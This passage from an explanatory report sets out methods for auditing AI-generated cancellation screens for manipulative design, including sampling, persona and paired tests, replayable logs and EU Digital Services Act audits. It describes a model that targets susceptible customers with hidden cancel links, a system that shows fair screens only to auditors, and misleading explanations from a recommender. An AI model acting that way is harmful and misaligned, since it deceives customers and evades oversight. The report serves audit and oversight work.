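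The calculation for the 2% group helps only if the auditor knows which group that is. An auditor who tests pensioners when the model targets people in a hurry may find no manipulation in a thousand screens. Ten yes-or-no traits make 1,024 possible groups, so testing every group with 29 screens would take 29,696 screens, about 20 times as many as random sampling needs. An auditor who doesn't know whom a system might target should therefore start with a random sample of real screens, then use any suspicious cases to choose groups for closer testing.

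An auditor who checks 2,995 screens and finds no bad ones can be fairly confident that the rate of bad screens is below 1 in 1,000. But a service that shows a million cancellation screens a year could still show hundreds of bad ones.

### Inventing customers

An auditor without access to real screens can use a persona test, in which invented users with set traits request screens. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works for social media. The auditor writes profiles and scripts their behaviour, has software or people act them out, records what the platform shows them, and looks for the problem in question. The paper cites the Wall Street Journal's 2021 investigation of TikTok's recommendations as an example of this kind of audit outside research.

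People can also pose as customers. In the European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023), mystery shoppers found at least one manipulative design on 97% of the most popular websites and apps in the EU. Difficult cancellation was among the five most common types. The 97% isn't directly comparable with the 11% from the 2019 crawl, because the crawl was much narrower.

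Invented customers follow a script, which will leave out things real customers do that its writer didn't anticipate. Solarova and colleagues warn that current audits of this kind are artificial and hard to replicate, and that small choices, such as session length, can change the conclusion.

The system may also behave differently under test. An operator could show fair screens to accounts that it has linked to auditors. This can also happen unintentionally, if a test account lacks the history that makes the model use a grey link. An auditor can check for this by comparing the test screens with real ones from the same group. If 10% of the real screens have a grey link, the probability that none of 29 test screens has one by chance is only about 5%.

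### Changing one thing at a time

A persona test can show that some customers get a grey link. To find out why, the auditor can use a paired test, which changes one trait or one commercial interest and keeps everything else the same. Solarova and colleagues trace audits of this general kind to social science in the 1960s.

Solarova and colleagues outline a test of whether a platform personalises advertising to minors. The auditor would invent two groups of users, one aged 14 to 17 and the other 18 to 25, with the same mix of interests, genders and locations. Each user would spend up to an hour a day on the platform for 20 days, and the auditor would count the advertisements that matched their interests. Solarova and colleagues would conclude that the platform profiles minors unless the minors see significantly fewer matching advertisements than the adults. This is a mistake, because a small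 test may miss a real difference. The auditor needs to decide in advance what difference matters and use enough users to detect it.

In their audit of design-time code, Chen and colleagues compared the results of rules that favoured the business with the results of rules that favoured users. They kept the two sets of rules similar in length, complexity and jargon, so that a difference between the results would come from whose interests the rules favoured. An auditor with access to the streaming service's system prompt could run a similar test on the screens it generates at runtime by removing the instruction to retain customers. Without that access, the auditor could compare the cancellation screens of customers on cheap and expensive plans, or compare the steps for cancelling with those for upgrading.

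The model will produce different screens even when the inputs are the same, so comparing one pair of screens proves very little. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20% in the share of manipulative screens, the auditor needs about 200 screens in each group. First comparing the screens shown to two sets of identical customers would show how much the results normally vary.

A paired test can miss a design that depends on a combination of traits, such as being in a hurry and on an expensive plan. A difference between pages also isn't necessarily unfair, since some customers benefit from a different page.

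### Screens from real customers

Customers can donate their screens by sending screenshots or installing software that records certain pages. Researchers have long used submissions from the public to classify manipulative designs, and Mathur and colleagues suggest collecting from users the pages that their crawler couldn't reach. Donated screens come from accounts with real histories, which invented customers can only imitate.

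Screenshots that people choose to send are useful as examples but not for estimating how often a manipulative design appears, because people angry about a cancellation page are more likely to send it than people who never noticed the cancel link. Software that records every cancellation page avoids this bias, but the volunteers who install it may still differ from other customers. If the susceptible 2% of users make up only 1% of volunteers, the number of screens needed rises from 1,497 to 2,995. The recordings can also include names, payment details and reasons for leaving, so the software should remove what the audit doesn't need before anything leaves the customer's device.

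### Logs that can replay a screen

The operator can keep its own records instead of depending on volunteers. Saved records helped Mathur and colleagues trace messages on shopping sites. When a shop announced that "Jane from Washington, DC" had just bought something, they could search the saved traffic for that name and place to find which server had sent the message. These searches, along with manual checks, helped them identify the 22 outside companies that supplied such messages.

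For a generated interface, a useful log would contain:

- the customer's request and the system prompt
- the exact version of the model and its settings
- the customer data and search results that the model received
- the generated code, any later changes to it, and the page as the browser displayed it
- what the customer clicked

The saved code and pictures let an auditor display the original page again. The rest of the log lets the auditor run the request many times, both unchanged and with one part changed. If the grey link appears in 20 of 100 runs with the customer's history and in 2 of 100 without it, the history almost certainly affects how often the link appears. Such tests become impossible if the provider retires that version of the model, so the log must also include the displayed page.

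A model's own explanation for a screen is a poor substitute for these records. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never commented on anything. For 34% of their videos, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos".

Full logs are a serious privacy risk because they would record who wanted to leave, what reason they gave and what the service knew about them, perhaps including money problems. Removing these details protects customers, but may also remove whatever led the model to use the grey link. Keeping a random 1% of screens is enough to estimate rates at a large service, but if a customer complained, there would be a 99% chance that the service had no copy of the screen they saw. A reasonable compromise would be to keep every displayed page until the customer has been charged a few more times, and the full record for only a small random sample.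 The operator could still remove embarrassing cases, so the auditor has reason to compare the logs with screens from volunteers.

### Comparing what people do

Unlike the methods so far, an outcome comparison doesn't require anybody to recognise the manipulative design, so it could also reveal a trick that isn't on anybody's list. The operator sends a random share of customers to a neutral fixed page and the rest to the generated one, then compares how the two groups behave. The experiments on grey buttons and hidden terms worked this way, though they compared fixed pages. The method suits generated interfaces because it evaluates the whole system, even if no two customers see the same screen.

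The operator would need about 500 customers on each page to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 20.0% to 27.5%, as in the earlier invented example. A rise doesn't prove manipulation, since the generated page may have made a better offer. The operator would also need to ask the customers who stayed whether they had meant to. An average can hide harm to a small group, and the supposedly neutral page may also have flaws. Outsiders can't run this test without the operator's help.

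### Adding up the harm

An auditor who finds several kinds of manipulative design may want to say how bad they are overall. Lin (2026), in *Vibe-Coding or Vibe-Shifting?*, proposes a "Deception Severity Index" for tools that generate interfaces at design time. Each design gets a weight according to the harm it could do:

| Tier | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Cancelling is as easy as joining | 0 |
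| Medium | Wording that shames people for refusing | 1 |
| High | Terms hidden in low-contrast text | 3 |
| Critical | A free trial that becomes a paid plan without warning | 5 |

Lin proposes scoring a tool by the sum of *f*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ, where *f*ᵢ is how often designs in tier *i* appear and *s*ᵢ is the weight of that tier. Lin plans to test this method on 600 designs made with neutral, business-oriented, creative and openly manipulative prompts. Software would flag suspicious designs, and people would then check them. Lin reports no results.

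An unexpected charge should count more than a shaming sentence, but how much more is a judgment. With these weights, five shaming messages count as much as one unexpected charge. The total also grows with the number of screens tested, so a fair comparison would need to divide by that number. The total doesn't show who gets the bad screens either. Ten critical designs in 1,000 screens score 50 points whether the model shows them to users at random or shows them all to people in debt. An audit of a generated interface should therefore report the rates for each group alongside any total.

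### What can European auditors and researchers see?

The Digital Services Act gives outsiders two legal ways to get data from very large platforms and search engines. They don't apply to the streaming service, which is neither a very large platform nor a very large search engine. ChatGPT's search function is covered, so OpenAI will have to provide this access too.

Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) explains that the auditors are entitled to all relevant data, including data on algorithms. More detailed rules require them to test algorithmic systems if they have reasonable doubts about compliance, and they may also test without such doubts.

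Auditors have used these powers cautiously. Holznagel found little sign of broad testing in the first round, and YouTube's auditors declined to give any assurance on the design and operation of its algorithms. Amazon's auditors covered only the aspects of its algorithms that they considered relevant to the legal requirements (Amazon, 2025). TikTok's auditors said they couldn't tell whether users' settings had worked throughout the year, because the recommendation system kept changing. Solarova and colleagues attribute this partly to methods from financial auditing, in which auditors check whether a control works at one moment and assume that it will keep working.

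The thresholds can also be too coarse. In the audit of Google Play published by Google (2025), the auditors generally treated error rates above 5% as material, and lower rates only if the problem was serious in kind. That threshold applied to other duties, such as handling complaints. If an auditor applied it to manipulative design, a system could pass even if it showed a manipulative screen to every member of a group that makes up 2% of users.

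The audited company also chooses its auditor. X's first auditor criticised how X had assessed the risks of its service. Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that X rejected the recommendations on those risks and then hired another firm, which gave no conclusion on duties that the European Commission was investigating. Across all services, the share of positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% in the second round of audits, according to KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026). The rise could reflect better compliance or more lenient auditing.

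Article 40 lets the Commission and national regulators demand data to check compliance. It also lets approved researchers apply for data to study systemic risks. The Commission adopted a delegated act in 2025 that sets out the procedure for researchers. Wezenbeek (2025), a Commission official, announced on 29 October that the new rules applied from that day. Apple's *Independent Audit on the App Store* (2025) records no data requests from the authorities between June 2024 and May 2025, but that period ended before the new rules took effect.

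Researchers could use this route to request a sample of generated screens and the conditions that produced them. A company can object that it doesn't have the data, so the right may be of little use if nobody kept the screens. For services outside the Act's special regime, such as the streaming service, EU law lets consumer authorities make test purchases under a false identity, so they could run persona tests.

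### Have auditors looked at personalised screens?

The published audits of Zalando and Facebook give no sign that auditors checked personalised interfaces under Article 25, the ban on manipulative design by online platforms. The auditors of Zalando, a fashion retailer and marketplace, inspected its German website and iPhone app from May 2024 to April 2025 and chose an example for each question. They looked at the login fields to check whether choices were neutral, and they subscribed to a newsletter and cancelled it to check whether leaving was harder than joining. The published procedures mention no test with different kinds of customer, and the auditors concluded that Zalando complied.

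The auditors noticed that the "that's ok" option on the consent banner was "clearly more evident" than the others. But they decided that this was not a dark pattern under the Digital Services Act, because they treated consent banners as a matter for the GDPR. The exclusion in Article 25(2) can therefore remove a visible imbalance from the audit, whatever its effect on customers.

Facebook's first auditors skipped Article 25(1) because the Commission was already investigating it. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom found that deleting a Facebook account was significantly harder than creating one, according to DSA Observatory's *Investigation*. The group could find this by using the service, without special access to data.

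These two audits concern platforms that people designed, and they can't represent all audits. OpenAI hasn't had its first audit yet. Since Article 25 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT's generated screens, auditors would have to examine them when assessing ChatGPT's systemic risks. Albert found that auditors mostly checked whether companies had documented a process for managing such risks. An auditor who did the same for ChatGPT could give a favourable opinion without looking at a generated form.

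### An audit plan for the cancellation screen

Suppose a regulator or the streaming service itself hires an auditor with full access. The audit could combine the methods as follows:

1. **Set the standard.** Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down what every cancellation process must do, such as offering a prominent cancel button and stopping the charges. The auditor also records the model version and system prompt.
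2. **Sample real runs.** The auditor draws 3,000 random cancellation runs from the logs, each from a different customer, and compares them with the standard. Software can help to sort them, but people should also check some of those it passes.
3. **Test likely targets.** The auditor creates ten kinds of customer, including people who have abandoned forms, people on expensive plans and people who seem to be in a hurry. Each kind gets 30 runs from fresh accounts, enough for a 95% chance of finding a design that appears in 10% of that group's runs.
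4. **Look for causes.** The auditor compares 200 runs with the retention instruction and 200 without it, then does the same for a history of abandoned forms. For any bad screen found earlier, the auditor replays the request 100 times with the customer's data and 100 times without it.
5. **Compare outcomes.** The service randomly sends 500 departing customers to a neutral fixed page and 500 to the generated one. Two weeks later, it asks those who stayed whether they meant to.
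6. **Check from outside.** Volunteers donate their cancellation screens, and testers whom the service doesn't know about try to cancel. If their results are much worse than those in the logs, the auditor investigates the logs.

Steps 2 to 4 involve about 4,100 runs before any replays. One person reviewing them at two minutes each would need about 140 hours, which a large service could easily staff. The outcome comparison would take longer because of the two-week wait, and it should stop early if customers on the generated page are clearly paying for months they don't want.

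An auditor without access to the service's data could still do the persona tests in step 3 and all of step 6, but would have to guess more about whom the model targets. In either case, the results apply only to the system the auditor tested. The service should repeat steps 2 and 3 whenever it changes the model, the system prompt or the measure it optimises. If it retrains the model on customers' reactions every week, it needs to draw a new sample every week.
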